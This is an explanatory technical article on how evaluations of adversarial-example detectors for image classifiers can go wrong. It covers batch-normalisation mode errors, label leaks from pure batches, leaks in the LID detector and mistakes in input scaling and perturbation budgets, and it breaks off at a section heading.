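# Evaluation errors in adversarial-example detection: batch normalisation, input scaling, clipping and ROC curves

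## How a detector of adversarial examples is built and scored

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The standard case is a photograph that looks unaltered to a person but gets the wrong label from a neural network. Researchers first tried to build classifiers that would label such inputs correctly. This proved difficult, and by 2017 several groups had turned to detectors, which leave the classifier unchanged and flag suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten of these early detectors and defeated every one with attacks designed for it. Researchers have continued to publish new detectors, several of them in 2026.

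Researchers usually evaluate a detector by its ROC curve or the area under that curve. Before computing any scores, the evaluation code loads images, rescales them, attacks a copy of each, groups them into batches and runs them through a network. If any of these steps treats the clean and attacked copies differently, apart from the attack itself, the scores can reflect that difference, and a useless detector can look close to perfect.

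### Classifiers, attacks and budgets

An image classifier turns pixel values into a label. In a neural network, the last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the label is the class with the largest probability. Attacks often use the logits directly because the probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude, which Carlini and Wagner explain makes them hard to optimise.

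An adversarial example for a clean image x with correct label y is a second image x′ that is close to x but that the classifier gives a label other than y. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. A norm measures how close the two images are by giving the size of the change x′ − x. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and L0 is the number of pixels that changed.

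The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make, measured in a stated norm and pixel range. For example, *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests budgets from 8/255 down to 1/255. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

The size of the change that ε allows depends on the norm and the pixel range. An image from CIFAR-10, a common set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If pixels range from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An ε of 1 is therefore a small change in L2, but in L∞ it is enough to turn black into white.

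The usual test attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. It starts at a random point within the budget around x, computes how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back inside the budget. It then repeats the step many times. For the L∞ norm one step is

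x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇L)),

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Proj cuts each pixel's total change back to between −ε and +ε. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of this kind. The attack that Carlini and Wagner use looks for the smallest change that succeeds, with no fixed budget. An adaptive attack, in the sense of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is tested on.

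### A score and a threshold

A detector assigns each input a number, called the detector score, and classifies the input as adversarial if the score is above a threshold. Methods differ mainly in how they compute the score. The operator chooses the threshold based on how many false alarms they will tolerate.

One detector that Carlini and Wagner examined runs the same image through the network repeatedly (30 times in their tests), each time with a different random selection of units switched off, which is called dropout. The score is the variance of the outputs across those runs, summed over the classes, so it is zero if every run gives the same output. With a threshold of 0.02 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the detector caught 96% of the adversarial examples from two early attacks and flagged fewer than 1% of clean digits. A noise-based detector similarly measures how much the classifier's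 output changes, but adds random noise to the image instead.

For some scores, low values suggest that an image is adversarial. Kernel density estimation compares an image's internal representation in the network with those of training images in the same class, and treats low density as suspicious. Reversing the sign makes the score fit the convention that high means adversarial. Whether adversarial images actually have lower density has to be tested, however. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the adversarial version had a higher density than the original image in 80% of cases, so the detector should have treated high density as suspicious instead.

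### One input or a whole set

All of these methods judge a single image. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) first tests whether a whole set of inputs comes from the same distribution as clean data. The test computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that measures how far apart two samples lie, between the suspect set and a clean one. It then resamples the data 10,000 times to estimate how large the statistic would be if the two sets did not differ, and rejects the suspect set if the resulting p-value is below 0.05. On MNIST, 50 FGSM examples were enough for the test to reject in all 200 repetitions, and it accepted clean sets about 95% of the time. Grosse and colleagues state that the test cannot identify which inputs in a set are adversarial. To detect single inputs, they separately propose adding an "outlier" class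 to the classifier.

Researchers have disagreed since then about how well MMD works. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attack, and the test missed sets of 100 images on MNIST and even a set of 10,000 on CIFAR-10. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defended the statistic against the reported failure. Zhou and colleagues report that a recent MMD test detects 91% of adversarial sets of 100 inputs, 78% of sets of 50 and 59% of sets of 20. Their own statistics detect nearly all sets of ten at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

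A claim about detecting adversarial inputs in sets needs to be evaluated on sets, so each trial is a set of stated size with a stated share of adversarial inputs (Zhou and colleagues vary the share from 100% down to 20%). A false alarm is a clean set that the test flags as adversarial. Zhou and colleagues note that their test checks whether two distributions are equal, so a harmless shift in the data can also set it off. Discarding a flagged set also discards its clean inputs. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, try to avoid this loss by cleaning up the flagged inputs instead.

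A per-input claim is stronger because it requires an image's score to depend only on that image and any random noise the method adds, not on the other images processed with it. Software does not enforce this. For example, the *art.defences.detector.evasion* module of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library of attacks and defences, processes 128 images at a time by default and returns one verdict per image. The output has the same form whether or not the images in a batch affected one another's scores.

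Detecting adversarial inputs in sets can be much easier than detecting them one at a time. If scores are independent and normally distributed, and adversarial scores are on average 0.2 standard deviations higher than clean ones, a random adversarial input outscores a random clean one 56% of the time, which is barely better than chance. If the scores are instead averaged over batches of 128 inputs, each all clean or all adversarial, the adversarial average is higher 95% of the time. An evaluation that lets batch averages affect individual scores will therefore report set-level performance as per-input performance.

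### From image file to score

The table shows how one colour value of one image changes during a typical evaluation, in a clean and an adversarial copy. The numbers are invented for illustration. The attack uses its full L∞ budget of 8/255, both copies receive a noise draw of +0.05, and the channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The last column lists where the code could process the two copies differently, based on the order of operations. It does not describe faults in any particular published detector.

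| Step | Clean copy | Adversarial copy | How the branches can diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load from file | 200 | 200 | Different file formats, resizing or cropping |
| Scale to [0,1] | 0.784 | 0.784 | Division by 255 in one branch only, or twice |
| Attack | 0.784 | 0.816 | Intended difference; also rounding, and the loss of images on which the attack failed |
| Add noise, if the method does so | 0.834 | 0.866 | Noise of different strength, or in one branch only |
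| Clip to [0,1] | 0.834 | 0.866 | Clipping in one branch only, or at different limits |
| Normalise by channel mean and standard deviation | 1.337 | 1.463 | Different constants, or a skipped step |
| Form a batch | – | – | Pure batches in place of mixed ones |
| Forward pass | logits | logits | A network whose output depends on the rest of the batch |
| Score | one number | one number | Different settings or number of noise draws |
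| ROC curve | clean group | adversarial group | Different source images in the two groups |

Normalisation subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation, because the network was trained on inputs in that form. In the example, it increases the difference between the two copies from 0.031 to 0.125 without changing the picture. The same attack therefore has a different ε before and after normalisation, so a budget ε needs to be stated with its pixel range.

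The attack comes early in the list but depends on later steps. PGD needs the network's gradients, so each iteration runs its own normalisation and forward pass, whose settings may differ from those used for scoring. For example, batch normalisation uses the current batch's statistics when the network is in training mode and stored statistics when it is in evaluation mode.

The choice of images deserves as much attention as their pixel values. Evaluators often keep only the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier, which is reasonable because a failed attack produces nothing to detect. But images that are easy to attack may be unusual even before the attack, perhaps because the classifier was already unsure of them. If the clean group contains every image and the adversarial group only the easy ones, a score that measures uncertainty could separate the groups even without an attack.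 Limiting the clean group to the originals of the adversarial examples that were kept avoids this problem. *GraphRectify* (2026) reports the classifier's accuracy on clean and adversarial inputs alongside its detection results, which at least shows whether the attacks worked.

### True positives, false positives and the area under the curve

Once every input has a score, each threshold gives two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100%. On ImageNet-1k, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports a TPR of at least 98.8% throughout, with an FPR kept "under 55%"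 at ε = 1.0. Despite the high TPR, an FPR near that limit would mean that the detector flags about half of all clean images.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, and the AUC (some papers write AUROC) is the area under it. Suppose four clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four adversarial inputs score 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Lowering the threshold past one score at a time gives these points:

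| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.50 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.35 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2/4 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The curve rises by 1/4 whenever the threshold passes an adversarial score and moves right by 1/4 whenever it passes a clean one. Each clean input adds a column of width 1/4 to the area under the curve, whose height is the share of adversarial inputs that score above that clean input. From left to right the heights are 2/4, 3/4, 1 and 1, so the area is 1/4 × (2/4 + 3/4 + 1 + 1) = 0.8125.

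Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to pair an adversarial input with a clean one, and the adversarial input has the higher score in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16 = 0.8125. In general, the AUC is the probability that a random adversarial input scores above a random clean one, with ties counted as half. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.982 against PGD and 0.880 against FGSM on CIFAR-10, so a PGD example scores above a clean image in about 98 of 100 random pairs, and an FGSM example does in 88.

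The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no choice of threshold. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes it as a threshold-independent measure of how well the two groups separate. A deployed detector does need a threshold, and Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%, as *NeuroTrace* (2026) does.

### The one permitted difference

AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, whatever causes the separation. If a coding error added 0.5 to every adversarial score in the toy example, the lowest would become 0.8, above the highest clean score of 0.7. The AUC would rise from 0.81 to a perfect 1, even though the detection method had not improved.

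In any such evaluation, the two groups should therefore differ only in the adversarial perturbation. Any other difference could let the detector separate the groups without detecting the perturbation.

Ordinary image processing can increase the MMD more than an attack does. Grosse and colleagues measured the MMD between MNIST training images and several other sets of images. It was 0.105 for unaltered test images, 0.281 for FGSM at a budget of 0.07, and 0.603 for FGSM at 0.275. Mirroring the images gave 0.306, and subsampling them gave 2.159. If an evaluation resized only the clean images or only the adversarial ones, a test based on MMD could give a strong result that had little to do with the attack.

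Some misleading cues come from the perturbation itself, so they remain even when the branches are kept equal. Carlini and Wagner reproduced a detector that separated clean from adversarial MNIST digits by their principal components, the main directions in which the images vary. They traced its success to the border of the image, where clean digits are almost always exactly zero and typical attacks leave small positive values. An attacker could remove this cue by leaving the border unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Grosse and colleagues noticed a similar cue in a malware dataset whose features are all 0 or 1, where attacks such as FGSM produce values in between and are therefore trivial to detect.

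## Batch normalisation in the wrong mode

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. In training mode, these layers use the mean and variance of the current batch, so an image's score depends partly on the other images in the batch. If evaluation code leaves the network in this mode and scores clean and adversarial images in separate batches, a detector can separate the two groups using differences between the batches, even if it cannot tell whether an individual image is adversarial.

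The calculations below use the batch-normalisation formula to work out the size of this effect. The relevant experiments were on classifiers, and none documents this fault in a published detector.

### What the two modes compute

Each layer of an image network produces a set of channels, and each channel is a grid of values that responds to one kind of pattern. Batch normalisation treats every channel separately. In training mode, it collects the channel's values at all positions of all images in the batch, computes their mean μ_B and standard deviation σ_B, and converts each value x into

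y = γ · (x − μ_B)/σ_B + β.

The network learns the scale γ and the shift β during training and keeps them fixed afterwards. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, from a widely used deep-learning library, adds a small constant (0.00001 by default) to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. Here σ_B includes that constant. In evaluation mode, the layer instead uses its running statistics μ_R and σ_R, which it stored during training:

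y = γ · (x − μ_R)/σ_R + β.

Everything in this second formula except x is a constant, so an image's output depends on that image alone. For example, if γ = 1, β = 0, μ_R = 0.40 and σ_R = 0.50, evaluation mode always turns a channel value of 1.0 into 1.20. Training mode also gives 1.20 if the batch happens to have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.50. If the other images raise the batch mean to 0.46 and the standard deviation stays the same, training mode gives 1.08 instead.

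Any single other image in the batch has little influence on an image's output. Let N be the number of values of the channel in the batch, and let x̂ be a value after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation σ_B. Differentiating the training-mode formula shows that a change in another value x_j changes the output y_i at the rate −γ(1 + x̂_i x̂_j)/(N σ_B), which is tiny for large N. But an attack on every image in the batch can push thousands of values in the same direction, so that their small effects add up.

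PyTorch users have to call eval() to switch a network out of training mode before testing it. They often confuse this call with the settings that turn off gradient computation. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the two are "completely orthogonal", so code that disables gradients may still run the network in training mode.

Calling eval() does not help if a layer was created with track_running_stats=False. Such a layer stores no running statistics, so PyTorch uses the statistics of the current batch in evaluation mode as well. Other kinds of normalisation avoid the problem. Group normalisation, for example, computes its statistics within each image, so the other images in the batch have no effect on it. Xie and Yuille (2019) tested it as a replacement for batch normalisation in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*.

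### How a pure batch reveals the label

Batches that are all clean or all adversarial are easy to produce by accident. An attack function typically takes a batch of clean images and returns a batch of adversarial ones, and the simplest evaluation loop scores each batch without mixing the two.

The leak is easiest to see when normalisation follows a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative values with zero. Many values entering the normalisation layer are then exactly zero, and in training mode each of them becomes

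β − γμ_B/σ_B.

In training mode, batch normalisation maps every ReLU zero in a channel to the same number for all images in the batch, so the number identifies the batch. With γ = 1 and β = 0, this number is −0.80 for a clean batch with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.50. If an attack raises the mean to 0.44 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the number becomes −0.88. Later layers receive this number wherever the ReLU produced a zero, so it can affect the logits and any detector score computed from them.

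Some networks apply batch normalisation after the ReLU. Ma (2018) added it after the convolution and ReLU layers in a September 2018 update to *lid adversarial subspace detection*, the released code for a detector discussed below. The attack functions in that code explicitly select evaluation mode, so they avoid the fault. More commonly, normalisation comes before the ReLU. In that case no fixed value can serve as a tag, but every output still depends on μ_B and σ_B.

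The earlier comparison of single inputs with batches of 128, which assumed a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, also indicates how much a tag can reveal. A simple model gives the general formula. Let each image have its own mean in some channel, and measure these means in units of their standard deviation across images. Clean images follow a normal distribution around 0, and the attack moves adversarial images to a distribution around δ with the same spread. The difference between a random adversarial image and a random clean one has mean δ and variance 2. The adversarial image therefore has the higher value with probability

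AUC = Φ(δ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Averaging over a pure batch of m images leaves the shift at δ but reduces the variance of each average to 1/m. The difference between an adversarial and a clean average then has variance 2/m, which gives

AUC = Φ(δ√(m/2)).

The tag falls as the batch mean rises (for positive γ), so a detector that uses it has to treat low values as suspicious. Apart from this reversal of sign, and if σ_B stays roughly constant, the tag separates the groups as well as the batch mean does. For δ = 0.2, the formula gives these values:

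| Images in a pure batch | AUC of the tag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.556 |
| 8 | 0.655 |
| 32 | 0.788 |
| 128 | 0.945 |
| 512 | 0.999 |

Every row uses the same attack and images. Only the batch size changes, which should not affect a detector that judges one image at a time.

The table covers a single channel and a score that consists only of the tag. Real scores also vary for reasons specific to each image, which weakens the effect. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the same units, the AUC for batches of 128 images falls from 0.945 to about 0.86. But a network has many channels, and combining them strengthens the effect. With 16 independent channels, each shifted by 0.2, a detector that combined them well would reach an AUC of 0.71 on single images and 0.999 on pure batches of 32. Detectors that train a classifier on internal network values are especially vulnerable to this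 error, because training can find the combination of tags that best separates the groups.

Making every batch half clean and half adversarial removes the leak, because both halves then have the same tag and it carries no information about the label. If the number of adversarial images per batch is random, a small leak remains, because each adversarial image slightly raises the mean of its own batch. For δ = 0.2 and batches of 128, this leak alone gives an AUC of at most about 0.505.

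Pure batches also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose an evaluation scores 1,024 images, half clean and half adversarial, in batches of 128. It then has at most eight independent tags, four per group. For a score with no real signal, the standard error of the AUC would be about 0.02 with 1,024 independent scores, but it is about 0.22 with eight. If the two groups did not differ, the four adversarial tags would still all lie above the four clean ones with probability 1/70, and all below them with the same probability. A confidence interval that treats the images as independent would therefore be too narrow.

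### Evidence that attacks shift batch statistics

The model assumes that attacks move channel statistics in a consistent direction. Xie and Yuille found such a shift in a large ImageNet network trained on both clean and adversarial images, with separate batch-normalisation layers for each kind but shared convolutional filters. In 20 randomly chosen channels, the two sets of layers had clearly different running statistics, with larger means and variances for the adversarial images.

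This result may overstate the shift in a typical detector evaluation. The attack had a budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, twice the common 8/255, and Xie and Yuille suggest that smaller budgets bring the two kinds of image closer together. The network had also used separate normalisation layers for the two kinds throughout training, which may have widened the gap.

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, ran PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 validation images through a small residual network trained in the ordinary way, and found that the statistics of each batch did not match the running statistics. The size of the mismatch varied between batches, but the channels that were off in one batch tended to be off in a similar way in others. A tag needs this kind of consistency, because a shift that changed direction from batch to batch would carry little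 information about the label.

Measuring the leak directly would require comparing adversarial batches with clean batches of the same size, because clean batches also deviate from the running statistics by chance. Neither study reports the shift relative to the variation between images, so δ = 0.2 remains an assumption.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence that the other images in a batch can change a network's output for a given image. Wu, Jia and colleagues studied classifiers that deliberately use batch statistics at test time to cope with changed image conditions. They used standard datasets corrupted with noise, snow and similar distortions. In each trial, they planted a few malicious images in a batch of 200 and tried to make the classifier give one untouched image a randomly chosen label.

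Ten planted images were enough in 99.47% of 375 trials on the corrupted ImageNet images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 10 were enough in 25.87% of 750 trials, 20 in 55.47% and 40 in 92.80%. Planting 40 images in the batch could also raise the error rate across the untouched CIFAR-10 images, from 10.73% to 28.02%.

Wu and colleagues designed the planted images to have this effect, whereas an ordinary attack is meant only to change the label of the image it perturbs. Their results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical case. Still, they show that when a network uses batch statistics, an image's label can change without any change to its pixels. Any detector score based on the network's output could change too.

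### When training mode hides a real difference

Training mode can also make a good detector look useless, because it subtracts the batch mean from every image. Suppose the signal is a channel's mean, which the attack shifts by three standard deviations. In evaluation mode, a detector that uses this channel has an AUC of Φ(3/√2), or 0.98. In training mode with pure batches, the normalised values average zero in every batch, whether clean or adversarial, so the shift disappears and the AUC drops to about 0.5.

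The same layer can therefore leak the label through its zeros while removing a real signal elsewhere. Which effect is stronger depends on the network and on how the detector computes its score, so an AUC measured in training mode is unreliable whether it is high or low.

Awais and colleagues measured how much of an attack this subtraction can undo. They tested classifiers on five datasets, first with running statistics and then with the statistics of the batch being classified, which held 128 images. They did not retrain anything. The table gives the share of images the classifiers labelled correctly:

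| Dataset | Clean, running statistics | Clean, batch statistics | PGD, running statistics | PGD, batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 7.7% | 69.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.7% | 93.6% | 1.5% | 32.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 87.2% | 23.1% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 58.7% | 7.3% | 18.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 63.5% | 4.4% | 19.0% |

Awais and colleagues conclude that attacks make the running statistics inaccurate and that batch statistics correct for this. But if the attacks targeted the network with running statistics, part of the gain may be because switching to batch statistics tested them on a different function from the one they were built to fool. The size of the gain also depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 25.5% to 52.5% for a 38-layer residual network, but only from 53.7% to 57.6% for VGG16, an older design.

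Under either explanation, if an evaluation keeps only the adversarial examples that fool the classifier and then scores them with the network in training mode, many of them may no longer fool it. The detector is then scoring images that the network labels correctly but the evaluation counts as successful attacks.

An evaluator might not notice the wrong mode, partly because it can have little effect on clean accuracy, as the table's clean columns show. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet, changing the mode moved clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Xie and Yuille observe that in ordinary classification the batch statistics are usually close to the running statistics by the end of training, so the difference between the modes is negligible in practice. Accuracy fell by about five points on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, drops that a careful evaluator could catch by comparing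 the results with the network's published accuracy.

### Running statistics that change during the evaluation

A forward pass in training mode also changes the network. Each time a batch goes through, the layer updates its running mean by the rule

new value = (1 − a) · old value + a · batch value,

and treats the running variance in the same way. PyTorch calls a the momentum and sets it to 0.1 by default. Turning off gradients does not stop the update, because the layer applies it during the forward pass and not through the optimiser. PyTorch's guide gives this as a reason to call eval(): otherwise the network updates its running statistics on validation data.

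After n batches, 0.9ⁿ of the original value is left, which is 43% after eight batches, 12% after 20 and 1.5% after 40. An evaluation of a few thousand images can therefore largely replace the channel means and variances learned during training. The weights stay the same, so comparing only the weights would not reveal the change.

The altered running statistics affect the scores when the code later switches to evaluation mode. An evaluation might score the clean images in evaluation mode, generate the attacks in training mode, and then return to evaluation mode to score the adversarial images. PGD runs a forward pass at every step, so 40 steps on a single batch update the running statistics 40 times and reduce the weight of their original values to 1.5%. The code therefore scores the clean images with the original network and the adversarial images with an altered one, so even unperturbed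 images would get different scores in the second group.

If the code generates all the attacks first and then scores both groups in evaluation mode, it at least treats both groups the same way. But the network's running statistics now come largely from the last adversarial batches, so the detector's AUC may not apply to the original network. Changing the order of the evaluation, or repeating it without reloading the network, can also change the result.

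How fast the statistics drift depends on the momentum setting. If momentum is None, PyTorch keeps a simple average over all batches seen so far, so 20 more batches would hardly change the statistics of a network that has already processed 100,000 in training. Evaluators can notice unwanted updates by checking PyTorch's count of the batches each layer has processed in training mode.

Training mode also activates dropout, so the same image gets a different output each time. In a noise-based detector, this would add variation unrelated to the detector's own noise. In mild cases this only makes the scores noisier, but it could also distort the comparison if the two groups ran in different modes.

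Some detectors need dropout, such as the one described earlier that scores an image by the variance of the network's outputs over repeated runs. Turning dropout on can easily introduce the batch-normalisation fault. In PyTorch, calling train() on a whole network activates dropout but also switches every batch-normalisation layer to batch statistics. To avoid this, a programmer has to activate only the dropout layers and leave the rest of the network in evaluation mode.

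### A related leak: comparing an image with its own original

A detector can depend on a batch even without batch normalisation. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li et al., 2018) proposed a score based on the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. The score estimates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the radius captures four times as many neighbours in a flat two-dimensional sheet of points and eight times as many in a three-dimensional cloud. Ma and colleagues argue that an attack pushes an image off the surface on which normal images lie and into a region of higher dimension.

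They estimate LID from the distances r₁ to r_k between an image and its k nearest neighbours in a reference set:

LID = −[(1/k) · Σ log(r_i/r_k)]⁻¹.

To save time, the detection method compares each image with a single minibatch of 100 normal images. At each layer, it measures the distances between the network's internal values for the image and for its k nearest neighbours in the minibatch. It then trains a logistic regression on the resulting numbers. For CIFAR-10, k is 20.

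In the published algorithm, the reference set for an adversarial image is the minibatch of clean images that the attack started from, so the image's possible neighbours include its own unperturbed original. For a new input of unknown status, Ma and colleagues prescribe a minibatch of normal training images, which would not contain the original. But they computed their test scores by applying the training algorithm's steps to minibatches of test images, so the detector could compare each adversarial image with its original, which it could not do in real use.

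This can raise or lower the scores, depending on how the code treats the original. The following cases are derivations. Suppose first that the code keeps the original as a neighbour. In the early layers, a small perturbation leaves an adversarial image very close to the original. Take an image with an LID of 10 and k = 20, so that the terms −log(r_i/r_k) average 0.1 and sum to 2.0. If the original replaces one typical neighbour at a hundredth of the distance r_k, its term alone is 4.6, and the estimate falls from 10 to about 3. A logistic regression could use this drop to identify adversarial images, although Ma and colleagues expected them to have higher LID.

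Suppose the code drops the nearest neighbour of every image, a natural shortcut because a clean image is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero and the formula cannot handle a zero. In the early layers, this also removes the original of an adversarial image, and the leak disappears. In the later layers, a successful attack may have moved the image so far that another image is closer than the original. The code then drops a real neighbour for the adversarial image but only the image itself for the clean one. For k = 20, losing the nearest real neighbour raises the estimated dimension by roughly 15% if the distances follow the distribution the estimator assumes. This bias would make adversarial images look higher-dimensional even if they were not.

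Excluding the original by its position in the minibatch would avoid both problems, as would drawing the reference set from the training images.

The evaluation's one partial safeguard was a set of noisy images that the detector had to treat as harmless. Ma and colleagues made them by adding random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation. Each noisy image also has its original in the minibatch, so the detector cannot separate noisy images from adversarial ones just by whether an original is present. It might still separate them by their distance to the original, because an attack usually changes a network's internal values more than random noise of the same size does. A deployed detector could not measure that distance.

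Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the LID detector had a reported AUC of 0.992 on MNIST, 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and 0.976 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A detector that combined kernel density with dropout uncertainty had reported AUCs of 0.954, 0.938 and 0.907 on the same datasets. These figures don't show how much, if at all, the clean originals contributed to them.

Two findings suggest that the leak was not the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues found that the LID scores became distinguishable, with an AUC above 0.5, only in the dense layers near the output. An original image kept in the minibatch should stand out most in the early layers, where it lies closest to its adversarial version. (This finding does not rule out early-layer scores that separated the groups in reverse, with an AUC well below 0.5.) Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local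 Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective against adversarial examples made with a different network. If they used the same kind of minibatch, the detector failed even with the originals present. Running the detector again with training images as the reference set would show whether the leak was the whole explanation.

### Legitimate uses of batch information

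A detector can validly use batch statistics if it will have the same kind of batch in use. DisCoPatch, a method from 2025, fills each batch with patches of a single image. The batch mean and variance then describe that image alone, and an operator can compute them for any new image without knowing whether it is adversarial.

The set-level tests described earlier are also legitimate, because they are only meant to judge whole sets. For such a test, the AUC of 0.945 in the example above would be a fair result for sets of 128 images.

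A detector that uses batch statistics but is meant to judge single images must work on the batches its operator will have. If images arrive one at a time, every batch contains one image, and the network may stop working altogether. Awais and colleagues found that accuracy fell towards zero when they computed the statistics from very small batches.

If images arrive in groups, most images in a group will usually be clean. In the model above, making 10% of a batch of 128 adversarial shifts the batch mean by only 0.02 standard deviations. The AUC for distinguishing this batch from a clean one is Φ(0.16), or 0.56, compared with 0.945 for a batch that is entirely adversarial. Even when the attack can be detected from the batch mean, the adversarial images cannot be identified from it.

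## Wrong input scaling and unequal preprocessing

Code can represent the same picture with values from 0 to 255, from 0 to 1, from −1 to 1, or in normalised units, and a change of 8/255 alters the picture by a different amount in each. If an evaluation confuses two of these ranges, the attack is weaker or stronger than the stated budget, or the network receives images scaled differently from its training images. If the error affects only the clean or only the adversarial images, a detector can separate the two groups by their scaling alone.

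No published detector of adversarial examples is known to have had any of these faults. The documented cases come from neighbouring fields, and the figures below for adversarial examples are derived rather than taken from documented cases.

### Converting a budget between pixel ranges

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. OpenMV's *Normalization*, a guide for a camera platform, lists [0,1] and [−1,1] as common input ranges for networks. Many networks also need the channel normalisation described earlier.

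Each of these conversions has the form v = a·p + b, where p is the pixel value on the [0,1] scale. The shift b cancels when the clean image is subtracted from the adversarial one, so an L∞ budget only has to be multiplied by a. This factor is 255 for the 0–255 range, 2 for [−1,1] and 1/std for normalised inputs, where std is the channel's standard deviation. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the conversions are:

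| Range | Colour value 200 | Budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 200 | 8 |
| [0,1] | 0.784 | 0.031 |
| [−1,1] | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| Normalised | 1.422 | 0.157 |

Papers differ in the range they use. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), an early detector paper, states its budgets on the 0–255 scale. Someone who copies a budget without its range can easily make one of these errors:

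| What the code does with ε = 8/255 | Real budget on the [0,1] scale |
|---|---|
| Adds it to inputs already divided by 0.2 | 1.6/255 |
| Adds it to inputs on the [−1,1] range | 4/255 |
| Adds it to inputs on the 0–255 range | 0.03/255 |
| Divides it by 0.2, but runs the attack in [0,1] | 40/255 |

PGD's step size needs the same conversion as ε. If the code converts ε for normalised inputs but leaves the step size at 2/255, then with a standard deviation of 0.2, each step moves a pixel by only 0.4/255. Ten steps can move it at most 4/255 from its starting point, which is half the budget when ε is 8/255.

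Some networks have no single conversion factor between their input units and pixel values. Alibi Detect's *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10*, a worked example from a library of detectors, standardises each image by its own mean and standard deviation. A fixed L∞ budget of 0.1 in the standardised units would allow a change of 6 on the 0–255 scale for an image with a standard deviation of 60, but only 3 for an image with a standard deviation of 30.

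The simplest remedy is to run the attack in [0,1] and normalise afterwards. The PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) computes the gradient on normalised images, converts the images back to [0,1], applies FGSM and normalises the result. Programmers can also make normalisation the first layer of the network, so that all code outside the network works in [0,1].

Other code converts the budget instead. ODIN, a method for detecting inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection), changes each input slightly before scoring it:

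x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇L).

The detector therefore has its own perturbation budget, ε. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin*, the optional argument norm_std holds the channel standard deviations. The code divides the sign of the gradient by them, so ε is still measured on the [0,1] scale even though the input is normalised. The library's CIFAR-10 example, *ODIN*, takes the standard deviations from the network's preprocessing and sets ε to 0.002.

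If the user leaves out norm_std, the code applies ε in the input's own units. For inputs divided by 0.2, an ε of 0.002 is equivalent to 0.0004 on the [0,1] scale. Another library, detectors, has no such argument and always uses the input's own units. Both conventions are legitimate, but copying an ε from one library to the other can change the perturbation size by a factor of five.

### How a wrong budget changes the result

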